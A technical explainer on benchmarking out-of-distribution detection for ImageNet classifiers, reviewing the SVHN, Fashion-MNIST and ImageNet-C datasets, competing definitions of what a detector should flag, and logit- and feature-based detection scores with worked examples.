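# Testing out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet with SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet-C

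## What the benchmark tests and which images it uses

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input falls outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. In image classification, the model is usually a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The detector is an extra test that either accepts the network's answer or flags the picture as foreign. Researchers evaluate a detector by measuring how well it separates ordinary test photographs from pictures in another collection. In the large-scale version of this test, the ordinary photographs come from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The other collection can be almost anything. Three that recur in the literature are SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and ImageNet-C (ImageNet's own photographs with artificial damage such as noise or blur).

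An ImageNet-1K classifier assigns one of its 1,000 labels to every picture, even when none of them is correct. ImageNet-1K has a class for golden retrievers, so the classifier will probably label a sharp photograph of one correctly. If the same photograph is heavily blurred, a correct label still exists, but the classifier may not choose it. ImageNet-1K has no class for house numbers or, despite its hundreds of animal classes, for giraffes. The classifier may therefore label a giraffe as a gazelle and a house number cropped from a street scene as an odometer.

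The reason lies in the last step of the network. For each class $k$ the network computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

Every $p_k$ is positive and they sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/1000, and the classifier reports the class that has it. No entry stands for "none of these". The softmax also discards useful information, because only the differences between logits affect the result. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do logits of −8, −9 and −10. A picture that matches every class badly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that matches its class well.

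### Two kinds of shift

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it is the kind of image the classifier was trained for, which here means an image of one of the 1,000 classes. Test images can depart from this in two ways, which we can distinguish with some notation. Let $P(x)$ be the distribution that produced the training images, $P(y|x)$ the probability that label $y$ is correct for image $x$, and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of training labels. A prime marks the same quantities for the test images.

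- **Covariate shift** is a change in how images look while the correct label stays the same: $P'(x) \neq P(x)$, but $P'(y|x) = P(y|x)$ and $\mathcal{Y}' \subseteq \mathcal{Y}$. The blurred retriever is a case, a corrupted known-class image.
- **Semantic shift** is a change in what images show: $\mathcal{Y}' \cap \mathcal{Y} = \emptyset$. The giraffe is a case, a new-class image.

The house number has both kinds of shift, since its content lies outside the 1,000 classes and a tiny crop of a digit looks nothing like a typical ImageNet photograph. The condition on $P(y|x)$ is somewhat idealised, because with enough blur nobody could name the breed, but the benchmark keeps the original label.

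The image distribution $P(x)$ differs from ImageNet's in all three datasets, so a definition based only on images cannot distinguish new classes from corrupted images of known classes. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) gave an influential early definition of this kind. It posits an in-distribution $P_X$ and an out-distribution $Q_X$ over images, and defines the task as deciding whether a given image came from $P_X$. Blurred dogs are then as much out-of-distribution (OOD) as house numbers. In *OpenOOD*, a benchmark suite covering several in-distribution datasets, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued more narrowly that, for classification, "distribution" should mean the label distribution, and OOD images should share no labels with the training data. Whether a detector should flag ImageNet-C images therefore depends on which definition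 is used.

Yang and colleagues also divide new-class test sets by difficulty. Their near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, as with the giraffe, while their far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift, as with the house number.

### The four datasets

| Dataset | Source of the images | Size and colour | Classes | Test images | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Photographs from the web | Varies, commonly cropped to 224 × 224; colour | 1,000 | 50,000 (validation set) | Large-scale object recognition |
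| SVHN | House numbers in Google Street View | 32 × 32; colour | 10 digits | 26,032 | Reading digits in real scenes |
| Fashion-MNIST | Product pictures from the retailer Zalando | 28 × 28; grey | 10 types of clothing, shoes and bags | 10,000 | A harder replacement for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation photographs with added damage | 224 × 224; colour | The same 1,000 | 50,000 in each of 75 versions | Measuring how well classifiers withstand damage |

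ImageNet's validation set serves as the test set because the organisers never released the labels of the official test set. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the SVHN count and reports 600,000 images in the whole collection, with 73,257 of them in the standard training split. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) gives the Fashion-MNIST figures and also reports 60,000 training images. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes the 75 versions of ImageNet-C, which combine 15 types of corruption with 5 levels of severity.

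Image size matters because a typical ImageNet network takes 224 × 224 colour images. Each of these consists of 150,528 numbers, compared with 3,072 for an SVHN image and 784 for a Fashion-MNIST image. Putting a Fashion-MNIST image through such a network requires enlarging it eightfold along each side and copying its single grey channel into three colour channels. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty in neural networks, requires OOD images to have the same format as the ID images, including colour and input size. ImageNet-C meets this rule for ImageNet without conversion, but SVHN and Fashion-MNIST have to be converted first.

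Studies that list the same dataset in their results may also use different images from it. For SVHN, *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses all 26,032 test images. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses 1,000 images per digit, or 10,000 in total. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) sets aside 5,000 to calibrate its detector and tests on the remaining 21,032. The gap is far wider for ImageNet-C. The full set has 3.75 million images, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias* samples 10,000 of them.

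### From small pairs to ImageNet

The standard starting point for research on out-of-distribution detection is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel presented at a conference in 2017. Their detector needs only the classifier, and it flags an image when the largest softmax probability is low. Yang and colleagues list it as the first and most basic of the methods that work on an already trained network.

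Much of the work that followed used pairs of small datasets, one for training and the other as the source of out-of-distribution images. The best-known pair is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and SVHN. They are convenient to pair because both contain 32 × 32 colour images, so they need no conversion, and they share no classes, so there are no overlaps to sort out. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are convenient for the same reasons, as both contain 28 × 28 greyscale images and they share no classes.

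The difficulty of such a test depends on the pair of datasets. Yang and colleagues class Fashion-MNIST as near-OOD for MNIST, because the two share a similar background style, and as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. They also report a long-standing complaint that researchers building early benchmarks often chose easy OOD sets, on which a detector could do well by picking up superficial differences between datasets. Scores on some of these tests had passed 99%, so an improvement from 99.2% to 99.4% was no longer very informative.

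One response was to move to ImageNet and use OOD images that are harder to detect. Yang and colleagues built their ImageNet test mainly from collections of ordinary photographs, after removing images of ImageNet classes. They kept the older Textures, MNIST and SVHN datasets as the far-OOD group, which is the clearest precedent for testing an ImageNet classifier on SVHN's house numbers. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead included a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels among its ID sets and SVHN among its OOD sets.

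A single paper can show how the choice of intruder changes with scale. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, proposed a way to compute a network's uncertainty about an image with little memory, and tested it on networks from 15,000 to 200 million parameters. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random ID image scores as more in-distribution than a random OOD image, so that 0.5 is chance. Their main results cover these pairs:

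| Trained on | Tested against | AUROC of the new score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 |
| MNIST | KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 0.42 |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotated Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.57 |
| CelebA (faces) | Food-101 (dishes) | 0.95 |
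| CelebA | Held-out groups of faces | 0.72 |
| ImageNet | Eight held-out ImageNet classes | 0.37 to 0.83 |

Miani and colleagues test the small networks on the usual OOD datasets. For ImageNet, they instead held some classes out of training and used those as the OOD images, among them castles, flamingos, pineapples and volcanoes. This test is much harder because the held-out classes come from the same source as the training classes, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. The scores were 0.83 for volcanoes, 0.37 for odometers, and between 0.56 and 0.70 for the other six classes. These figures come from one trained network, so the order of the classes deserves little weight. The main ImageNet results don't include tests with SVHN, Fashion-MNIST or ImageNet-C.

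The 0.26 at the top means that a network trained on digits usually gave pictures of clothes a higher familiarity score than digits, even though a person can easily tell the two apart. Deep ensembles, which compare the predictions of several separately trained networks, scored 0.94 on the same pair.

### Present use

The small pairs are still used. In 2026, *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* tested MNIST against Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and *VOLTA* (2026) tested CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, SVHN and uniform noise. *VOLTA* also split Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, into 100 known and 100 new classes. Its method scored an AUROC of 0.85 on SVHN and 0.57 on the split. The two tests use different training classes, so the gap is only suggestive, but it agrees with the CIFAR-10 rows above.

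*Don't Collapse Your Features* also tests CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It calls this "domain shift" and reserves "semantic shift" for a filtered part of CIFAR-100. These labels are misleading because digits don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so SVHN brings a semantic shift too. You can't tell from a good result on SVHN which of the two shifts the detector responded to.

The pairs persist partly because many of their users are not studying OOD detection for its own sake. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared measures of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. No one can observe its true value, so they judged the measures by their performance on practical tasks, including OOD detection. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, then used each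 of those two as the training set in turn. Averaged over six kinds of model, their best measure reached 0.83 on SVHN and 0.88 on Fashion-MNIST, so these pairs are not saturated for every method.

Two of the same researchers, Wang and Chau, have since declined to use the test. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), they point out that OOD detection concerns shifts in the inputs, whereas the uncertainty they study comes from ambiguous labels. They also cite a 2025 critique by Li and colleagues of OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty. The objection doesn't apply when OOD detection is itself the goal.

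Work on ImageNet itself now largely uses photographs as the out-of-distribution images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports ImageNet results on five collections (SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), which do not include SVHN, Fashion-MNIST or ImageNet-C. *Multi-Method Ensemble* uses SVHN for the CIFAR networks but photographs for ImageNet.

The older sets still appear alongside ImageNet, one or two at a time. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, from November 2026, repeats the OpenOOD grouping of Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD for ImageNet. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 ImageNet networks that share one architecture but differ in training, adds MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to the OpenOOD sets as "extreme-OOD". ImageNet-C comes from a different line of work. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*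 (2025) calls it an OoD dataset and uses it to compare 3,000 network designs, but it tests generalisation, where a network should label the damaged images correctly and flagging them would count as a failure.

No published study appears to test an ImageNet classifier on exactly SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet-C. *One Model, Many Behaviors* comes closest, but it includes only one of the three by name. Experimenters therefore assemble the combination from separate practices, and it has no official suite or leaderboard. Results on a single set may be comparable to published ones if the images and their preparation match, but there is no published average over the three to compare against.

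## Deciding what the detector should flag

Whoever builds a test has to mark each image as one the detector should accept or one it should flag. House numbers are easy to mark because they are foreign to ImageNet by any definition. A blurred photo of a dog is harder because researchers have pursued at least four detection targets, some of which require flagging the photo and others accepting it.

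Each target is a labelling rule. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, $f(x)$ the classifier's predicted label, and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of training labels.

- **New-class detection:** flag $x$ if $y \notin \mathcal{Y}$. The test contains only unaltered known-class images and new-class images.
- **Failure detection:** flag $x$ if $f(x) \neq y$, whatever the reason.
- **Shift detection:** flag $x$ if it comes from any distribution other than the training distribution.
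- **Full-spectrum detection:** flag $x$ if $y \notin \mathcal{Y}$. The test also contains known-class images whose appearance has changed, and the detector should accept them.

In the table below, the dog belongs to one of ImageNet's breeds and the new species is an animal outside the 1,000 classes.

| Image | New-class | Failure | Shift | Full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog, classified correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
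| Clean dog, misclassified | Accept | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Blurred dog, classified correctly | Accept, but absent from the test | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Blurred dog, misclassified | Accept, but absent from the test | Flag | Flag | Accept |
| New species | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |

New-class and full-spectrum detection use the same rule and differ only in which images the tester includes. The choice of images matters because a detector can do very well on a standard new-class test and still flag every blurred photo of a dog.

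ImageNet-C consists entirely of images like the two blurred dogs, so its images change sides with the rule. Suppose that a classifier labels 4,000 of 10,000 ImageNet-C images correctly and that a detector flags all 10,000. For shift detection this is a perfect result. For failure detection it is 6,000 correct flags and 4,000 false alarms, and for full-spectrum detection it is 10,000 false alarms. An average over SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet-C that counts every image as one to flag therefore makes sense only for shift detection. (Fashion-MNIST is not quite tidy either. ImageNet-1K has a class for sandals, so a small grey sandal is arguably a known-class image with a changed appearance.)

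### Whether to flag the blurred dog

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) defend flagging corrupted images in *Expecting The Unexpected*. The usual objection is that a better classifier would label these images correctly, but they reply that such robustness is hard to achieve and that "it may be easier to raise a warning flag" than to give a correct answer. Their benchmark, BROAD, tests ImageNet detectors on five kinds of shift, including corruption. They also point out that many detectors can be added without changing the classifier's accuracy, whereas training for robustness may reduce accuracy on ordinary images (the evidence on this is mixed). Some changes are worth detecting even when the label is right. For example, a website's operators may want to identify synthetic images, and a security team may want to know about failed attacks as well as successful ones.

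BROAD takes its corrupted images from ImageNet-C and uses them in two tests. In the shift-detection test, a detector should flag every corrupted image. The error-detection test compares misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified clean ones. It leaves out corrupted images that the classifier gets right, so flagging them doesn't lower a detector's score. Guille-Escuret and colleagues use only the highest of the five severity levels, where robustness is hardest to achieve and their argument is strongest. The argument is less convincing for a faint blur that hardly affects the classifier.

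Medical imaging offers another case for shift detection. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) treats photographs of skin lesions as out-of-distribution when a colour chart or ink marks appear beside the lesion. Neither changes the diagnosis, but either could mislead a classifier trained on images without it.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor to the original OpenOOD suite, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) disagree. They argue that a detector should not flag a dog as unknown just because the picture's appearance has changed, since a person sorting dogs from cars would not do so. They add that systems commonly withhold the classifier's answer once the detector flags an image, so flagging blurred dogs wastes any robustness the classifier has.

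Their formal definition fits this position less well than their example does. Under the definition, a distribution is OOD, roughly, if nearly all of its images and labels fall where the training distribution has almost no probability. Photographs with heavy artificial noise would seem to be OOD by this definition, even with their labels unchanged. The blurred dog stays in-distribution because of a separate rule that only the label counts.

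Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also prefer correct answers to warnings when the change is mild. Hospitals, for example, want a classifier that works on images from another hospital's machines. Engineers design networks and training procedures to keep predictions stable under such changes, so using those predictions to detect the changes works against the design. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, likewise want models to generalise to changed images of known classes and reject images of new classes.

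### Letting the classifier's errors decide

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, think it is a mistake to treat all the blurred dog images alike. They propose failure detection, which they call model-specific. The detector should accept an image if the particular classifier being used labels it correctly, and reject it otherwise. This means it should always reject images from new classes, but may accept or reject images from known classes, whether or not their appearance has changed.

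The two blanket policies then become special cases. Accepting every changed image would be right if the classifier labelled all of them correctly. Rejecting every changed image while accepting every clean one would be right if the classifier got all the clean images right and all the changed ones wrong. Real classifiers do neither. Averly and Chao tested several on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in other styles, such as paintings and sculptures. They flagged images by low softmax confidence, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images:

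| Classifier | ImageNet-R images classified correctly | ImageNet-R images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP, large transformer version | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassifies nearly two-thirds of the restyled images. Accepting every image would let those errors through, and rejecting every image would discard the correct answers on the rest. The large CLIP model, which learned from pictures and captions on the web, classifies most of the restyled images correctly and accepts them at least as often as ordinary ones. A shift-detection test would still count that as total failure.

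The choice of target also affects the threshold. Averly and Chao set theirs to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* ID images, instead of the usual 95% of all ID images. Misclassified images tend to have lower scores, so this threshold is stricter. With it, every detector they tried on the ResNet-50 accepted fewer new-class images. The stricter threshold also rejects more ID images, but the classifier gets most of the extra ones wrong.

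According to *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, research has gradually moved from detecting unseen classes towards failure detection. One drawback of failure detection is that the images the detector should flag depend on the classifier, so testing two classifiers on the same images creates two different detection problems. Another is that the detector should accept a badly damaged image if the classifier happens to guess its class correctly. Failure detection also groups a misclassified dog with a new species, which doesn't help someone looking for new species.

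### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Most detectors compute their score from the classifier's logits or its features. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline uses the logits. Features are the numbers that the network computes just before the logits, and a feature-based detector flags an image whose features lie far from those of the training images. Li and colleagues argue that neither approach measures whether an image came from another distribution, because the network was trained only to tell known classes apart. Low confidence means that the classifier does not strongly favor one *known* label, and distant features mean that the image produces an unusual pattern inside the network.

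In a small demonstration, they trained a network to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Their detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the training features. It separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network didn't need to distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from trucks and airplanes, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely.

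Classifiers can be unsure about ID images and confident about OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes classifiers unsure about them. When Li and colleagues compared only those ID photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new-class photographs, the AUROC was about 0.6. ImageNet classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ID images, so confidence-based scores could not separate the two. Across 14 ImageNet networks, confidence-based scores wrongly accepted over 60% of OOD images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images.

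To test how much better use of features could help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images. Even this "oracle" made mistakes on ImageNet-OOD, and some error remained for a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a curved boundary can separate images that a linear classifier cannot. Their result on selecting features is more persuasive. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions required OOD images. For one network, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist's photographs of wildlife.

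Li and colleagues also object to detectors that ignore the classifier, model the training images directly and flag any image with a low density $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x|\text{OOD})/p(x)$, and therefore on what the OOD images look like. They illustrate this with points on a line, where ID points follow a normal distribution centred on 0, OOD points follow one centred on 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the ID points gives −1.5 and 1.5 the same density, although a point at 1.5 is far more likely to be OOD. Flagging low-density points under this model gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks the points from left to right and reaches 0.92, the best possible.

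Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, agree about confidence but still want a model of $p(x)$ alongside the classifier. They ran five CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% SVHN images. The SVHN images were concentrated among those with the most uncertain predictions, but so were many CIFAR-10 images. Disagreement between the networks, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, was not systematically higher for the SVHN images. Disagreement among $M$ networks can also add at most $\log M$ to the uncertainty of their combined prediction, however strange the image. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system needs a separate estimate of whether the input belongs to its domain.

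Li and colleagues have evidence against relying on density for that estimate. They fitted a density model to ImageNet features, and detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse. They recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But their point about the ratio limits this recommendation, because nobody can compute that probability without assuming something about the other distribution.

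Defenders of ordinary detectors can fairly reply that the complaint depends on the target. If the aim is failure detection, doubt about the label is close to what the detector should measure. Li and colleagues count low confidence on photographs with several objects as a detector's mistake, whereas BROAD includes a set of photographs showing two known classes, which detectors are meant to flag. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system that screens for dangerous objects and reports only the hat when a knife lies beside it. Averly and Chao found that plain softmax confidence was generally the best of five scores at separating correct from incorrect answers, on both clean and changed images. However, the reply does not excuse confident answers on the striped textures, because a confident answer about a new class is wrong under all four targets.

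Faulty test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used near-OOD test whose supposedly new images included a class from the classifier's training set. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911. The paper presents this as an addition to Li and colleagues' argument, which it does not dispute.

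### Flagging only the changes that matter to the model

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, try to build the target into the score itself. They want to detect changes in the data that affect the deployed model and to ignore the rest. Let the training images have density $p$ and the test images density $q$, and let $f$ now be a single number that the model outputs, such as the probability of its chosen class. Their measure is

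$$S = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\nabla f(x) \cdot u(x)\big], \qquad u(x) = \nabla \log q(x) - \nabla \log p(x)$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest, and $u$ is the direction in which the data have moved. If the two are at right angles everywhere, the measure is zero, however far the data have moved. Computing the measure doesn't require a formula for $q$, because an equivalent expression uses only the test images, the model and an estimate of how $p$ varies.

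In Kozyra and Reinert's two-dimensional example, the training points follow a standard normal distribution, the task is to predict $x_2 - x_1$, and the test points have moved 10 units in some direction. If the move is $(m_1, m_2)$, the measure for an exact predictor reduces to $m_1 - m_2$. Moving along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ raises both coordinates equally, so the prediction stays the same and the measure is 0. Moving along $(1, -1)$ gives a measure of about 14. The average density under $p$ is the same in both cases because both moves carry the points equally far from the centre. Kozyra and Reinert saw the same behaviour on MNIST, where sliding a digit across a larger blank image changed neither the accuracy nor the measure, while rotating it lowered the accuracy and increased the measure.

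This resembles failure detection but needs no correct labels. The two can still give different results, because a change can move the model's output without making its answer wrong, and a new class may barely affect the output. The theory also concerns averages over many images, and Kozyra and Reinert caution that it does not ensure reliable decisions on individual images. For ImageNet-1K, the full calculation required too much computation, so they used simplified versions. The better of these had an average AUROC of 0.85 on five older OOD datasets, including SVHN, compared with 0.94 for ViM, a detector that combines features and logits. On images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier, it scored 0.77 and ViM scored 0.38. A score tied to the model's sensitivity should do relatively well on such attacks because they exploit that sensitivity.

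### Matching the target to the need

Zhang and colleagues list discovering new categories among the uses of OOD detection. A biologist searching wildlife photographs for species missing from the classifier's list needs full-spectrum detection, because many of the photographs will be blurred or badly lit pictures of known species, and each one the detector flags wastes the biologist's time. A standard new-class test is enough only if the incoming photographs are about as clean as the training ones.

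If flagged images go to a person who decides in the classifier's place, the target should be failure detection. The reviewer needs to see a misclassified dog whether or not the image is blurred, but doesn't need to see a blurred dog that the classifier got right. Aldomà and colleagues connect this kind of deferral to the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies systems that find the runway for a landing aircraft, cites earlier work by Guerin and colleagues showing that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

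Spotting a faulty camera calls for shift detection. The detector should flag a dirty lens even while the classifier still labels images correctly, because a technician would want to know about it. The classifier's own confidence is a poor way to detect such shifts, and the CLIP results suggest that it gets worse at this as classifiers become more robust. If the operator would rather ignore harmless changes, the task-aware approach is more suitable, and Kozyra and Reinert recommend it for monitoring models after deployment.

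Some systems need several of these at once. Dario and colleagues propose separate monitors for aircraft. One checks whether the operating conditions, such as the weather, are those the designers intended. Another looks for images unlike the training data even in acceptable conditions, and another looks for signs that the model is about to fail. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that the right response can differ even between shifts of the same broad type. Removing noise may be enough for one damaged image but useless for another, and the operator can't tell which from a single flag.

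## Scoring images and measuring detection

A detector turns each image $x$ into one number, the detection score $S(x)$. It accepts the image if the score is at least the threshold $\tau$ and flags it otherwise. In the formulas below, a higher score always means "more in-distribution". Some papers use the opposite sign, which only reverses the comparison. The target determines which images the detector should flag, but researchers use the same scores for all four targets.

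The scores below are post-hoc, meaning that they come from an already trained classifier without retraining it.

### From an image to its logits

ResNet-50 processes an image in three steps. Its many layers first reduce the image's 150,528 numbers to 2,048 features, which form a vector $h$. The final layer then combines the features into 1,000 logits, using a matrix of weights $W$ and a vector of constants $b$:

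$$z = W^\top h + b$$

Last, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A detector can use the numbers from any of these steps, but the later steps discard some information.

Since 2,048 features become only 1,000 logits, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues describe earlier work showing that an image can be altered drastically while its features change only in those directions. The result looks like no ID image, but the classifier stays confident. (The base-size vision transformer, another common ImageNet classifier, has only 768 features, so its 1,000 logits can preserve all of them.) The softmax then discards the overall level of the logits.

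### Scores from logits and probabilities

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The confidence score can be useful even if it isn't a trustworthy probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, which makes no sense as a probability. But real digits usually got higher values, so the score still separated the two groups fairly well. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their baseline with showing that a detector can work without a model of the images themselves.

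ImageNet creates a particular difficulty for MSP because many of its classes look alike. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that a classifier may divide its probability among several similar classes. A familiar dog can then get a low maximum probability merely because its exact breed is hard to determine. Their remedy, MaxLogit, skips the softmax and uses the largest logit:

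$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

The name comes from physics. Liu and colleagues define an image's energy as the negative of this quantity, so familiar images should have low energy and a high score.

A classifier with three classes is enough to show how these scores can disagree. Suppose that it knows golden retrievers, Labrador retrievers and odometers, and that it receives a photograph of a golden retriever (ID) and a house number (OOD):

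| Image | Golden retriever logit | Labrador logit | Odometer logit | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 8 | 7 | 1 | 73% | 8 | 8.31 |
| House number | 0 | 0 | 4 | 96% | 4 | 4.04 |

For the dog, the three exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097 and 3, which add up to 4,080. The largest probability is 2,981/4,080, or 73%, and the energy score is log 4,080, or 8.31. For the house number, the exponentials are 1, 1 and 54.6, which add up to 56.6. The largest probability is 54.6/56.6, or 96%, and the energy score is log 56.6, or 4.04.

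MSP ranks the house number as more in-distribution than the dog because the dog strongly matches two similar classes, which split the probability, while the house number weakly matches only one. Any MSP threshold that accepts the dog therefore also accepts the house number. An energy threshold of 6 accepts the dog but flags the house number.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference with an identity:

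$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

For the dog this is 8 − 8.31 = −0.31, the logarithm of 73%. Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful difference. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

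The energy score can also fail where MSP succeeds. For example, a dim photograph of a golden retriever might have logits of 4, 0 and 0, while a golden-furred animal of a new class has logits of 6, 6 and 0. MSP ranks them correctly, scoring the dog 96% and the new animal 50%. The energy scores are 4.04 and 6.69, so energy ranks them wrongly, as does MaxLogit. With 1,000 classes, moderate matches to many classes can raise the energy score above the largest logit by up to log 1,000, or 6.9.

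Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score, unlike MSP, is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the images. This link is weaker than it sounds, because the standard training loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, on which the energy score depends. Adding 5 to every logit of an image raises its energy score by 5 but leaves its softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Familiar images tend to get larger logits, but this needs to be checked by experiment for each network.

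Several later scores use the logits in other ways. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combine the largest logit with some of the next largest, choosing how many for each network. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose LogitGap, the average difference between the largest logit and the others. They found that ID images tend to have a higher largest logit and lower remaining logits than OOD images. In the three-class example, LogitGap is 4 for both the golden retriever and the house number.

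Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap wrongly accepts no more OOD images than softmax confidence does if the softmax temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The temperature divides every logit before the softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For ImageNet, the temperature must exceed 1,998, but the ordinary softmax uses a temperature of 1. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about how the two scores compare in normal use, and the case for LogitGap depends on experiments.

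*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN, which changes the image as well as the temperature. ODIN finds which direction to shift each pixel to raise the largest probability, shifts every pixel slightly that way, and runs the classifier again. It uses the new largest probability as the score. The shift tends to raise this probability more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments used a temperature of 1,000 and a shift of 0.0012.

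### Scores from features

The Mahalanobis score first needs the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the training features vary around their class averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = -\min_k\, (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

The inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary widely. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 1, and the nearest class average is at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from it, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/1 = 4, so the second point is much more unusual.

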